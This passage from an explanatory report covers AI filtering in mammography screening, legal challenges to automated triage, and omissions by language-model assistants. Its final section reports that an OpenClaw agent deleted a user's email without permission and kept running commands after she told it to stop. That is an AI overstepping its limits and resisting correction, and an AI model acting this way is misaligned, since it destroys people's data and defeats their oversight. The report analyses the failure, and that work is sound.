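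MASAI tested several changes together. Besides dropping the second reader for low-scoring women, it gave radiologists the scores and help finding suspicious areas, and told them to call back women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false. Extra cancers found among high-scoring women could hide a few additional misses among low-scoring women. Testing whether dropping the second reader alone did any harm would require comparing interval cancers among low-scoring women who had one reader with those among low-scoring women who had two. The trial did not score the control group's images, but researchers still could if the images are in storage.

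### AITIC: images that no one reads

The idea of leaving low-scoring mammograms unread dates back to at least 2020. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish study from that year that tested a "no radiologist" stream on past images from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. The newest prospective test, AITIC, took place in Córdoba, Spain, and appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 19 March 2026.

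OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial of 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. Under the AI strategy, the Transpara software classified images scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and no one read them. Two radiologists read the others with the software's help. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists also read every image without AI, so the exclusion ran in a kind of shadow mode and no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

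| | AI strategy | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Images no one read | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women called back | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy missed 24 of these, and the two-reader strategy missed 54. Eleven of the 24 were in images that no radiologist read. Radiologists read the other 13 with the software's help but missed them.

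The 19,917 unread images included 11 cancers, a false omission rate of 0.06%, or about one in 1,800. Those 11 were 5.6% of the 198 cancers that two readers found. A retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations had suggested that cutting reading by about 70% would miss a smaller share, 2.7% of screen-detected cancers, according to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

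Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a layered picture. Tomosynthesis accounted for just under half of the examinations. Based on the reported workload, about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans and 10,770 ordinary mammograms went unread, which gives rates of roughly one cancer in 1,000 and one in 5,400. The numbers are small, but the trial's other results also favour using the AI strategy with ordinary mammograms. It found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with ordinary mammograms, while detection hardly changed with tomosynthesis. A clinic that uses tomosynthesis would therefore take on a higher risk of missing cancers and gain little except saved time.

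AITIC could not measure interval cancers for each strategy. A woman could have further tests if either strategy raised a suspicion, so a cancer that the software excluded but the radiologists found could not become an interval cancer. The count of 11 is also a minimum because it includes only cancers that the two readers noticed.

### Outcome linkage step by step

To find the misses that radiologists don't notice, a screening programme has to wait and see who develops cancer. Reading a random sample of the excluded images is less useful here than it is for documents, because the misses are so rare. At AITIC's rate, a random sample of 1,000 unread images would have a 57% chance of containing none of the 11 cancers. Linkage covers everyone instead:

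1. Keep every score, low ones included, along with the image, the software version, the threshold on that day and the number of people who read the image.
2. Wait until the next screening is due, then match the list of women against a cancer registry. MASAI used the regional registry and also checked the medical records of women it had called back.
3. Pick out the women whose screening result was clear and who later had a cancer diagnosis.
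4. Have radiologists re-read the earlier images and decide whether the cancer was visible.
5. For each visible cancer, look up who or what passed it: the threshold, a single reader, or a joint discussion that dismissed a suspicion.

Step 4 matters because some tumours grow quickly and were not on the earlier image. No radiologist could have found those, so the filter did not cause the miss. Judging the earlier image fairly is hard, because radiologists who know that a woman developed cancer will look harder and may see a sign in an ambiguous shadow. Mixing her image with images from healthy women, without telling the radiologists which is which, reduces this problem.

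Estimates of the share of interval cancers that AI could have spotted on the earlier image range from about 5% to 78%, depending on the study, system and method, according to a review described in Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026). Hannah Milch, a co-author of the review, cautions that finding a cancer in hindsight does not show that AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

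Linkage requires a lot of material. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* used two AI models to score 129,385 examinations from a Norwegian hospital, dated 2008 to 2018, including 739 cancers found at screening and 208 interval cancers. The researchers also looked for high-scoring images from healthy women, and counted a woman as healthy only after two more clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

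MASAI was quicker, but its result still came out more than three years after the last mammograms in December 2022. The researchers allowed two years for interval cancers to appear and six months for the registry to record them. A programme that used the same filter in the meantime would have screened most of its women again before learning whether the filter was safe.

Programmes therefore also need a quicker warning, even if it is cruder, and the simplest is a weekly count of the share of images in each score band. When Google's mammography system was tried at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that researchers had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The scores in MASAI were supposed to put about 70% of images in bands 1 to 7, whereas the share in Córdoba was 64%. Staff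 could see from a change like this, within weeks, that the filter is excluding more or fewer women than they intended, although it doesn't show that the software is missing cancers.

### When excluded people are tested less

A cancer registry contains only diagnosed cancers. Women with high scores get further tests, while women with low scores may get none for two years. If a low-scoring woman has a slow tumour that causes no symptoms in that time, she will be counted as a correct exclusion when records are linked to the registry. This verification bias makes a filter look better than it is.

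MASAI's figures allow a rough estimate of its size. The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group (338 + 82) but only 355 in the two-reader group (262 + 93). Chance could explain some of this difference, but probably not all. If the two-reader group also had about 420 cancers, the readers found 262 of them, a sensitivity of about 62%, well below the 73.8% that linkage gives.

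The difference does not necessarily mean that 65 women came to harm, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused illness, and treating those is itself a harm. AITIC's AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, but only 10% more invasive cancers. In MASAI, Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which is somewhat reassuring. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because many of the undiagnosed cancers in the two-reader group should turn up then if they were real and growing.

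The same bias probably affected the study of care programmes. If Black patients saw doctors less often, some of their illnesses were missing from the records, and the true gap in health at a given score may have been wider than the researchers measured.

A programme could correct for the bias by giving a random sample of low-scoring women the more thorough test that high-scoring women get. Because so few low-scoring women have cancer, the sample would have to be very large, and most of the women in it would not benefit from the extra test.

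### Whether leaving images unread is worth it

The best argument for exclusion is that human readers are scarce and not especially reliable. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. German screening detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite using two readers. In AITIC, the strategy that left nearly two-thirds of images unread by people found 30 more cancers than having two people read everything. A programme that requires two readers to avoid missing 11 cancers may miss a larger number of others without noticing.

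But those gains came from the images that people did read. The radiologists could have read the high-scoring third with the software's help and read the low-scoring images as well. Compared with that option, leaving the low-scoring images unread finds no extra cancers and saves about 40,000 readings. Whether that saving justifies missing 11 cancers depends on what the radiologists would do instead. If they clear a waiting list for women with symptoms, patients may well benefit overall. The AI strategy also creates some extra work, since it called back about 220 more women than the standard one.

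*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the costs for the United Kingdom. Replacing one reader with AI saved £31 per woman and gained 0.00019 years of healthy life, while replacing both saved £160 and gained 0.00009 years. Keeping one reader therefore costs £129 more per woman for an extra 0.0001 years, or about £1.3 million per year of healthy life. The model's threshold for good value was £20,000, so it favours replacing both readers on value for money. This result depends on assumptions about how accurate the software would be with nobody checking it, and no trial described here has measured interval cancers under those conditions.

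Transpara's approval does not cover this use either. Its manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, says in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that regulators have cleared Transpara as an aid for physicians reading images, and that decisions about patients should not be based on its analysis alone.

The evidence supports the MASAI design much better than the AITIC one. Over two years of follow-up in MASAI, a single reader with AI support did about as well as two readers or better. A programme that wants to leave images unread could start with ordinary mammograms that have the very lowest scores, and keep two human readers for a random group of women to compare interval cancers between the groups.

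### Who can call a woman back

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide together whether to call the woman back (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In MASAI, the single reader could call a woman back or refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. All of these radiologists have the authority to act, but they have no reason to if no one reads the image.

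The existing alerts also depend on high scores. In a trial called ScreenTrustMRI, women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were high could have an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who had one were over five times less likely to have what the researchers called an early detection failure. These alerts return patients to review before harm occurs and correct the radiologists' mistakes, but a woman whose score is wrongly low gets no alert. In one study that Green Prophet describes, the software gave its highest score to only 39.4% of women with interval cancers, even on the last mammogram before diagnosis.

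People can also overrule a correct alert. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past records of 50,000 British women to simulate AI as the second reader of their images. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, other radiologists decided. They corrected many of the software's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who later proved to have cancer.

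If nobody read a woman's mammogram, the first sign of a missed cancer will probably be a symptom she notices herself. In MASAI, radiologists could recall women for symptoms they reported, and a programme that leaves images unread could likewise send any woman who mentions a lump to a radiologist, whatever her score. It could also tell women when only software has examined their mammogram, so that a clear result is less likely to make them ignore a lump. When it updates the software, it could rescore the stored images and have a radiologist read those whose scores have risen sharply. That might find a cancer months before the next appointment, whereas the registry would record it only after another doctor had diagnosed it.

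## Visas, credit scores and demoted posts: challenging a filter in law

A breast-screening programme can have a radiologist re-read an old image at any time, but people outside an organisation usually need a legal right to make it reopen a case. Many of those rights apply only to a "decision", so an organisation can answer a complaint about a filter by saying that the filter made no decision because a person decides later.

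### Britain's visa streaming tool

Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications. The tool rated the risk of each application red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account from the claimants' lawyers, says that officials examined applications from people with "suspect" nationalities more intensively, took longer over them and refused them much more often.

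*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports that the practice remained unknown until 2020. That year the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

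An applicant may be able to demand an explanation of a rating and contest it if the rating counts as a decision. If it is only a way of allocating work, she can challenge the officer's refusal but has little ability to challenge the rating that shaped it.

According to the Home Office, the tool removed nobody from the queue. But it affected how closely officers examined each application, and that alone can produce different refusal rates. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two countries contain a false statement, and officers find 80% of these when they examine an application closely but 30% when they skim it. If they closely examine applications from the country rated red and skim those from the country rated green, they will refuse 8% of the red applications and 3% of the green ones. Anyone who compared the ratings with the refusals would conclude that the ratings were right. Using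 the tool would also lead officers to miss risks, because false statements in another 7% of the green applications would go unnoticed.

No court ruled on any of this. On 3 August 2020 the government wrote that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. It also promised equality and data protection assessments and a new design by 30 October, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the Home Office did not accept the allegations. Palmiotto notes that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. Without them, outsiders cannot establish how much weight nationality carried. They would also need to know how often officers disagreed with the rating, which is the best evidence of whether a tool meant for "allocating"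 applications was in effect deciding them.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, faced a similar question about its scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

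Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered in December 2023 whether it covered SCHUFA. The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), applies three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
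2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that producing the score was an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The judges reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, since SCHUFA could withhold an explanation on the ground that it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

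Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to demand human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must provide similar safeguards.

The ruling depends heavily on the finding about lenders' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Palmiotto expects courts to find it harder to decide whether a score plays a "determining role" in fields where the evidence is less clear.

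### What the company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

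The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC, adds that customers must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

A general description of the algorithm is therefore not enough, and a page of formulas would not help most people. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion on a later case, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) read the judgment as requiring an explanation of how the particular result came about, in terms a non-expert can follow. For example, a company might say that it counted two late payments in 2022 and that the customer would have passed without them. The customer could then show that one of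 the late payments was somebody else's.

### Cases ranked low or never opened

Both judgments concern people who knew that a company had turned them down. In the earlier hiring example, the recruiter read the 45 applications that the software rated strong and rejected the other 405 unread. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case fits those 405 well, because every grade below "strong" led to rejection and the recruiter clicked "reject" without judging any of them. European regulators' guidelines, which Palmiotto discusses, count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers the relevant data. The 150 people whom a knock-out question rejected automatically have an even simpler case. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, whether it uses a fixed rule or a machine-learning model.

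A pure ranking is harder to classify. If the recruiter reads from the top and stops after fifty applications, number 51 goes unread partly because of its score and partly because of how many others applied and when she stopped. A court could still ask how often a low rank decides the outcome. If she opened four of the 405 low-ranked applications, the ranking alone eliminated 99% of them. If she opened 200 and telephoned ten people, it would be hard to say that the software had made the decision. Before suing, few applicants could obtain a log of which applications she opened.

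The visa tool would probably have been a weak case under this test. If, for example, officers refused 45% of applicants rated red and 5% of those rated green, the rating would matter a great deal, but more than half of the red applicants would still get visas, so a red rating would not lead to refusal in almost all cases. A discrimination claim suits such a tool better because the claimant can object to the unequal scrutiny itself.

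Some filters let only favourable decisions skip human review. Under the rules for ETIAS, an EU system for travellers who do not need a visa, software automatically issues a travel authorisation unless its checks produce a hit, and officials examine the hits. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 of the GDPR covers these approvals too, since a parallel law on policing refers to "adverse" effects and the GDPR does not. But travellers have no reason to contest an approval, so only someone auditing the system is likely to look for dangerous approvals.

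The GDPR requires companies to tell people in advance that they use automated decisions of this kind. An applicant can't learn from a paragraph in a privacy policy that the software has excluded her, so she has to suspect it and ask. The company normally has a month to reply and may have filled the job by then.

### Demoted posts

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes a user's post, demotes it or otherwise restricts its visibility to give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must provide the statement by the time the restriction begins, even if the user hasn't asked for it. This applies whether software or a person imposed the restriction.

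Article 20 then gives the user at least six months after being told about the restriction to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and software may not make them alone. Under Article 21, the user can also go to a certified dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide and whose decisions do not bind the platform. The user can go to court at any stage.

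Article 17 applies only if the platform restricts a post because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. A post may also appear far down the feed because software predicts that few people will like it. The audience may be equally small in both cases, but the user has no right to reasons for the ordinary ranking. A platform that wants to avoid giving reasons therefore has an incentive to attribute a demotion to relevance.

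### How Danny Mekić found a hidden restriction

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher with more than 20,000 followers on X (formerly Twitter), sued the platform over a demotion it had not told him about. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse. The headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account.

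Other users told him two days later that they could not find him. He wrote to X the same day and formally requested his data. X answered on 15 October with a standard message saying that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". He later told the court that X's contact form had shown no restriction on his account, and that he got an error message when he tried to object to a restriction through another form.

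On 16 October X reviewed the post again, found that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it without telling Mekić, according to the Amsterdam District Court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). In November X referred him to parts of its privacy policy. In a separate email dated 14 November, it wrote that its system had safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers, although Mekić was both. X did not tell him which post had caused the restriction until 12 January 2024, three months after the event and during the lawsuits.

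He won two cases in July 2024. In the first, on his data request, the Rechtbank Amsterdam found X's answers too general for him to check how it had used his data. The next day, a small-claims judge at the same court ruled on his claims under his contract and the DSA (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). The judge held that hiding an account from search restricts its visibility under Article 17 of the DSA, and that X had not given proper reasons for doing so.

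Proving the restriction was easier for Mekić than it would be for most people. Anyone can search for a name and see whether the account appears, which works like a paired test if other accounts still show up. X also admitted that it had removed him from search results and suggestions and hidden his posts from the timelines of people who did not follow him. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, warns that users may struggle to prove subtler demotions, particularly in recommendation feeds. Mekić could not have measured how much reach his posts lost, because only X could calculate the reach they would otherwise have had.

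Once the restriction was established, the judge expected X to prove its claims. X could not show that Mekić had received its email of 14 November, so the judge disregarded the email. The judge also rejected X's claim that sending individual reasons would be disproportionate, because X had not substantiated it.

The judge declared a breach of contract and awarded Mekić $1.87, which matches six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. Leerssen calls this the first award of damages under the DSA, although the judge based it on the contract. The judge also ordered X to provide a usable point of contact, with a penalty of €100 a day, but refused to order a statement of reasons or to declare X's conduct unlawful, since Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had shown no harm. A platform that explains a restriction only after the user sues can therefore leave the court with little to order.

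### What happened after the rulings

The Rechtbank Amsterdam had told X to give Mekić access to his data or pay a €4,000 penalty, but in March 2025 the parties were back in court, Leiden University (2025) reports. X had released notes from Guano, its internal record of actions taken on an account, with large parts blacked out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, two and a half years into the dispute over the records of a five-day restriction. By then Mekić had received about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The court ordered X to hand over almost everything else or pay €4,000 a day.

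The Dutch consumer and market regulator rejected Mekić's request for enforcement in March 2025. Members of parliament complained that it had done so partly because he was already suing. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (Van Bruggen, 2026), the government replied that the regulator may take a pending lawsuit into account. Users who sue may therefore be less likely to get a regulator's help. The government also wrote that the appeal ruling took effect immediately but that the parties must enforce it themselves.

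Leerssen mentions a larger award in Belgium, where a court ordered Meta to pay Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, about €27,000 for wrongfully limiting his visibility without disclosing it. The court relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which suggests that a demotion can fall under Article 22 if it affects someone seriously enough. For hidden demotions in general, Leerssen puts more hope in regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platform data. When he wrote, the European Commission was investigating how Facebook and Instagram demoted political content.

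### What the AI Act would add

The EU AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and examining visa applications, but it does not include social media feeds. The duties for these three uses now apply from December 2027.

An EU country could try the Home Office's argument that its tool merely sorted applications, because the EU AI Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk duties if it only performs a preparatory task and does not pose a significant risk. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a country that gave each visa applicant a risk rating would probably be profiling them. It might have a better argument if the tool only applied rules written by officials, since the Act is aimed at systems that infer their outputs.

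Three sets of duties matter for excluded cases:

- **Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26).** The system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not expressly require an entry for every case removed, with the threshold and the name of whoever approved it.
- **Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26).** The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and override its output. The organisation using it must give them the necessary competence, training and authority. For a filter, the sensible way to comply is to show them the excluded set and let them reopen cases, but the Act leaves the method open.
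- **Information and explanation (Articles 26 and 86).** Organisations must tell people when they use a listed system to make decisions about them or to assist in making them. Someone whom such a decision seriously affects can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation also covers a decision that a person makes on the basis of the system's output, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a recruiter click "reject". But it applies only if the employer has made a decision. An applicant whose file stays unopened, and who never receives an answer, would have to argue that leaving the file unopened was a decision.

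Six months of logs would often be enough for a complaint about a job or a loan, but far too little for outcome linkage. The Act also does not require a discard sample or give the excluded person a right to have the case reopened.

### Options missing from an American court's record

In the United States, software can also remove an argument or outcome from an official's options. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion piece by a data scientist, discusses eCAT, a program that examiners must use when they first assess disability benefit claims. The program takes them through a five-step test and generates the agency's official explanation, which judges later read. If its screens leave no room for a legally valid line of reasoning, the explanation will omit it, and a judge will probably assume that the examiner did not find it relevant.

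Talbert's main example is a software change that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using a particular rule to decide claims. The agency made the change without amending the regulation. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was correcting a common mistake, so the example shows that configuration can change decisions but not that eCAT suppressed a legitimate argument.

Talbert acknowledges that the stronger example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed the option to recommend "release" from the software that assesses whether to detain someone. One study he cites estimated that this halved releases. An officer's file would show a recommendation to detain without showing that the software could no longer recommend anything more lenient.

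American agencies must usually publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert argues that a software design should count as such a rule if officials must use it in decisions about legally protected interests, it limits the reasoning the law allows, and it shapes the record that courts review. Agencies might reply that the software only organises individual decisions, and the law does exempt rules about internal procedure. That reply is reasonable for a change in the order of the screens, but removing a possible outcome seems to be more than a procedural change.

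The ICE study also suggests that comparing outcomes before and after a software update might reveal such an exclusion, even though no single file would. The comparison is possible only if the agency keeps dated records of software changes.

### How the legal routes compare

| Route | Does the person learn of the exclusion? | Who must prove it? | What records must exist? | Can the remedy come in time? |
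|---|---|---|---|---|
| British discrimination claim | Usually not, unless someone investigates | The claimant, at least at first | None specific to the filter | Mostly for future applicants |
| GDPR | On request, if they suspect it | The person shows that the score was decisive; the company shows that it complied | Enough to explain the result | Rarely |
| DSA | Yes, if the platform complies | The user, if the platform denies it; the platform shows that it gave reasons | A statement of reasons | It can shorten a demotion |
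| AI Act | They learn that the system is in use | The Act does not settle this | Logs, for at least six months | Yes, if overseers check excluded cases |
| Talbert's proposal | The public learns of the design | Whoever challenges the design | A published draft and comments | Yes, if the agency consults first |

Only Talbert's scheme, which is still a proposal, would let outsiders object before a filter affects anyone. The DSA comes closest among existing laws, but a demotion takes effect immediately. Even with a prompt notice and a successful complaint, Mekić would have lost a day or two of readers while his subject was in the news. The GDPR and the British claim are better suited to changing a system than to saving a particular application.

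### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Companies object that explaining a filter would give away trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the CJEU requires the company to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal followed this procedure with Mekić's file. The judges read the unredacted Guano notes and considered each kind of redaction separately, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). Most of X's secrecy claims failed. The advertising labels, for example, showed only a level of reliability and revealed nothing about how the system worked. This procedure protects real secrets, but it helps only people who have already reached a regulator or court.

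Explanations could also help spammers and criminals evade the filter. The appeal judges accepted this argument from X on one point and let it give only the dates of automated actions, because exact times could show bot operators how fast its systems respond. X could not explain how showing the content labels to this user would help anyone get round its systems. Irion and colleagues argue that the Guano data reveal the results of moderation rather than its logic. That is convincing for one user's file. Someone who collected thousands of files might infer more, though Irion and colleagues consider the risk limited. The DSA also excuses platforms from giving reasons to those who post deceptive commercial content in bulk.

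Leerssen takes the burden of giving reasons seriously, because platforms restrict so many posts, and suggests that courts might one day exempt the most trivial restrictions. He considers the problem mostly theoretical for now, since many platforms do not appear to comply. The judge in Mekić's case pointed out that large platforms have stricter duties under the law, so X could not use its size as an excuse.

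Software that restricts a post can also send the notice, so most of the expense is in answering complaints. Suppose a platform demotes a million posts a month, 2% of the users complain, and each complaint takes ten minutes to review. The reviews would take about 3,300 hours a month, which is the work of 22 full-time employees. If 10% complained, the platform would need about 110. This would be a heavy burden for a small platform, though the DSA exempts the smallest firms from running a complaint system. It seems affordable for a company like X, which has 64 million users in Europe.

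## AI assistants that leave out options, warnings or instructions

Most of the filters described so far remove whole cases, such as a payment or a job application. A case can also reach its reviewer with part of it missing. This is a common risk with assistants built on large language models, the machine-learning systems that answer questions, summarise records and carry out tasks on a computer.

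A language model works only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed size. Material can fail to get there, or drop out, in three places:

- Retrieval never fetches it. An assistant that answers questions about a company's files usually doesn't read them all. A search program picks a few passages, and the model writes its answer from those. VelvetShark, in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, warns that a keyword search for "the API pricing decision" will miss a note that reads "we chose the $29/month tier".
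- A summary omits it. The model receives the whole record but has to shorten it, and leaves out a warning.
- Compression loses it. When a long conversation is about to fill the window, the software has a model summarise the older messages and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary lacks an instruction, the model no longer has it.

An answer based on an incomplete search can still read as complete because the model writes fluently from whatever the search returned. For example, a manager might ask whether her company can end a supply contract early. The search finds the contract, which allows this with thirty days' notice, but misses a later amendment that adds a €50,000 fee. The assistant answers "Yes, with thirty days' notice" and cites the right clause. If she follows the citation, she will find support for the answer but no mention of the fee, because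 the assistant cites only passages that the search returned.

### Omissions and inventions

A model can also make the opposite mistake, usually called a hallucination, and state something that has no basis in the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Two of the three wrote up physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone. A doctor who reads such a note can see the false sentence and delete it, but nothing in a note shows that a penicillin allergy has been left out.

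Checking every statement in a summary against the record finds invented facts but not omissions. If a patient's next doctor needs twenty facts and the summary gives only fourteen of them, all correctly, it passes the check even though 30% of the facts she needs are missing.

Omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations, though it is unclear by how much. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. In another evaluation, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

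Doctors leave things out too, so a note written by a clinician can't be assumed to be complete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves out much of the conversation.

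### What hospital summaries leave out

Lin and colleagues, at Stanford, studied the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a hospital stay. They built a detector that works in three steps:

1. A model that learned from past admissions estimates, for each sentence in a patient's notes, how likely a clinician would be to include its content in the summary.
2. The program takes the 100 sentences with the highest scores.
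3. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of them, and the program lists those it does not.

For each of 25 admissions, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the summary and gave two clinicians the detector's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions. The clinicians could read all the notes and did not know which method had produced each candidate. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 2.84. When a general language model judged the importance of each sentence instead, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 3.32.

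The clinicians judged only ten candidates from each method and could not count the rest, so these figures are not error rates for AI summaries. The gap between 5.64 and 2.84 shows how much doctors disagree about what belongs in a summary. Even the lower figure is about nine times the rate in the evaluation that found 46 omissions in 147 summaries. The summaries came from different systems, but part of the difference is probably that the Stanford clinicians had a list of specific sentences to judge.

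The detector also filters out information. The average test admission had nearly 600 sentences, and clinicians' own summaries reflected about 220 of them at least indirectly, so the detector's top 100 cannot include all of those. Because the model was trained on what clinicians used to write, it will probably also miss whatever they habitually left out.

### Why a second model rarely notices

Checking notes by hand is expensive, so companies often have a second language model, called a judge, read the transcript and the note and report any problems. Fox and colleagues tested judges on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair contained a clean note and a copy with one planted error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

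Eight judge designs each received a score for how reliably they rated the flawed copy below the clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on removed ones. Rewording the request or having several judges vote made little difference.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of those without. If 300 of 1,000 notes lacked a fact, it would flag about 111 of them, miss the other 189, and wrongly flag about 43 of the remaining 700. Both versions failed when a fact was missing from one section of the note but mentioned in another, such as a finding left out of the examination section that the diagnosis still referred to.

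In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, so the imbalance may be specific to language models. Fox works for a company that sells AI evaluation, and Fox and colleagues designed the two better methods themselves. They have released the test notes, so others can repeat the comparison.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote on X that an AI agent had been deleting her email without permission. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model run commands on the user's computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts.

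Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so the testing would not have covered the step that failed.

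A screenshot from Meta's safety director shows that she asked the OpenClaw agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept running commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

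OpenClaw had a stop command, but the software matched only exact phrases. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was built in, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenClaw's release notes for a version numbered 24 February list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as additions, and Yue had sent both. Her 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", would probably still not have matched.

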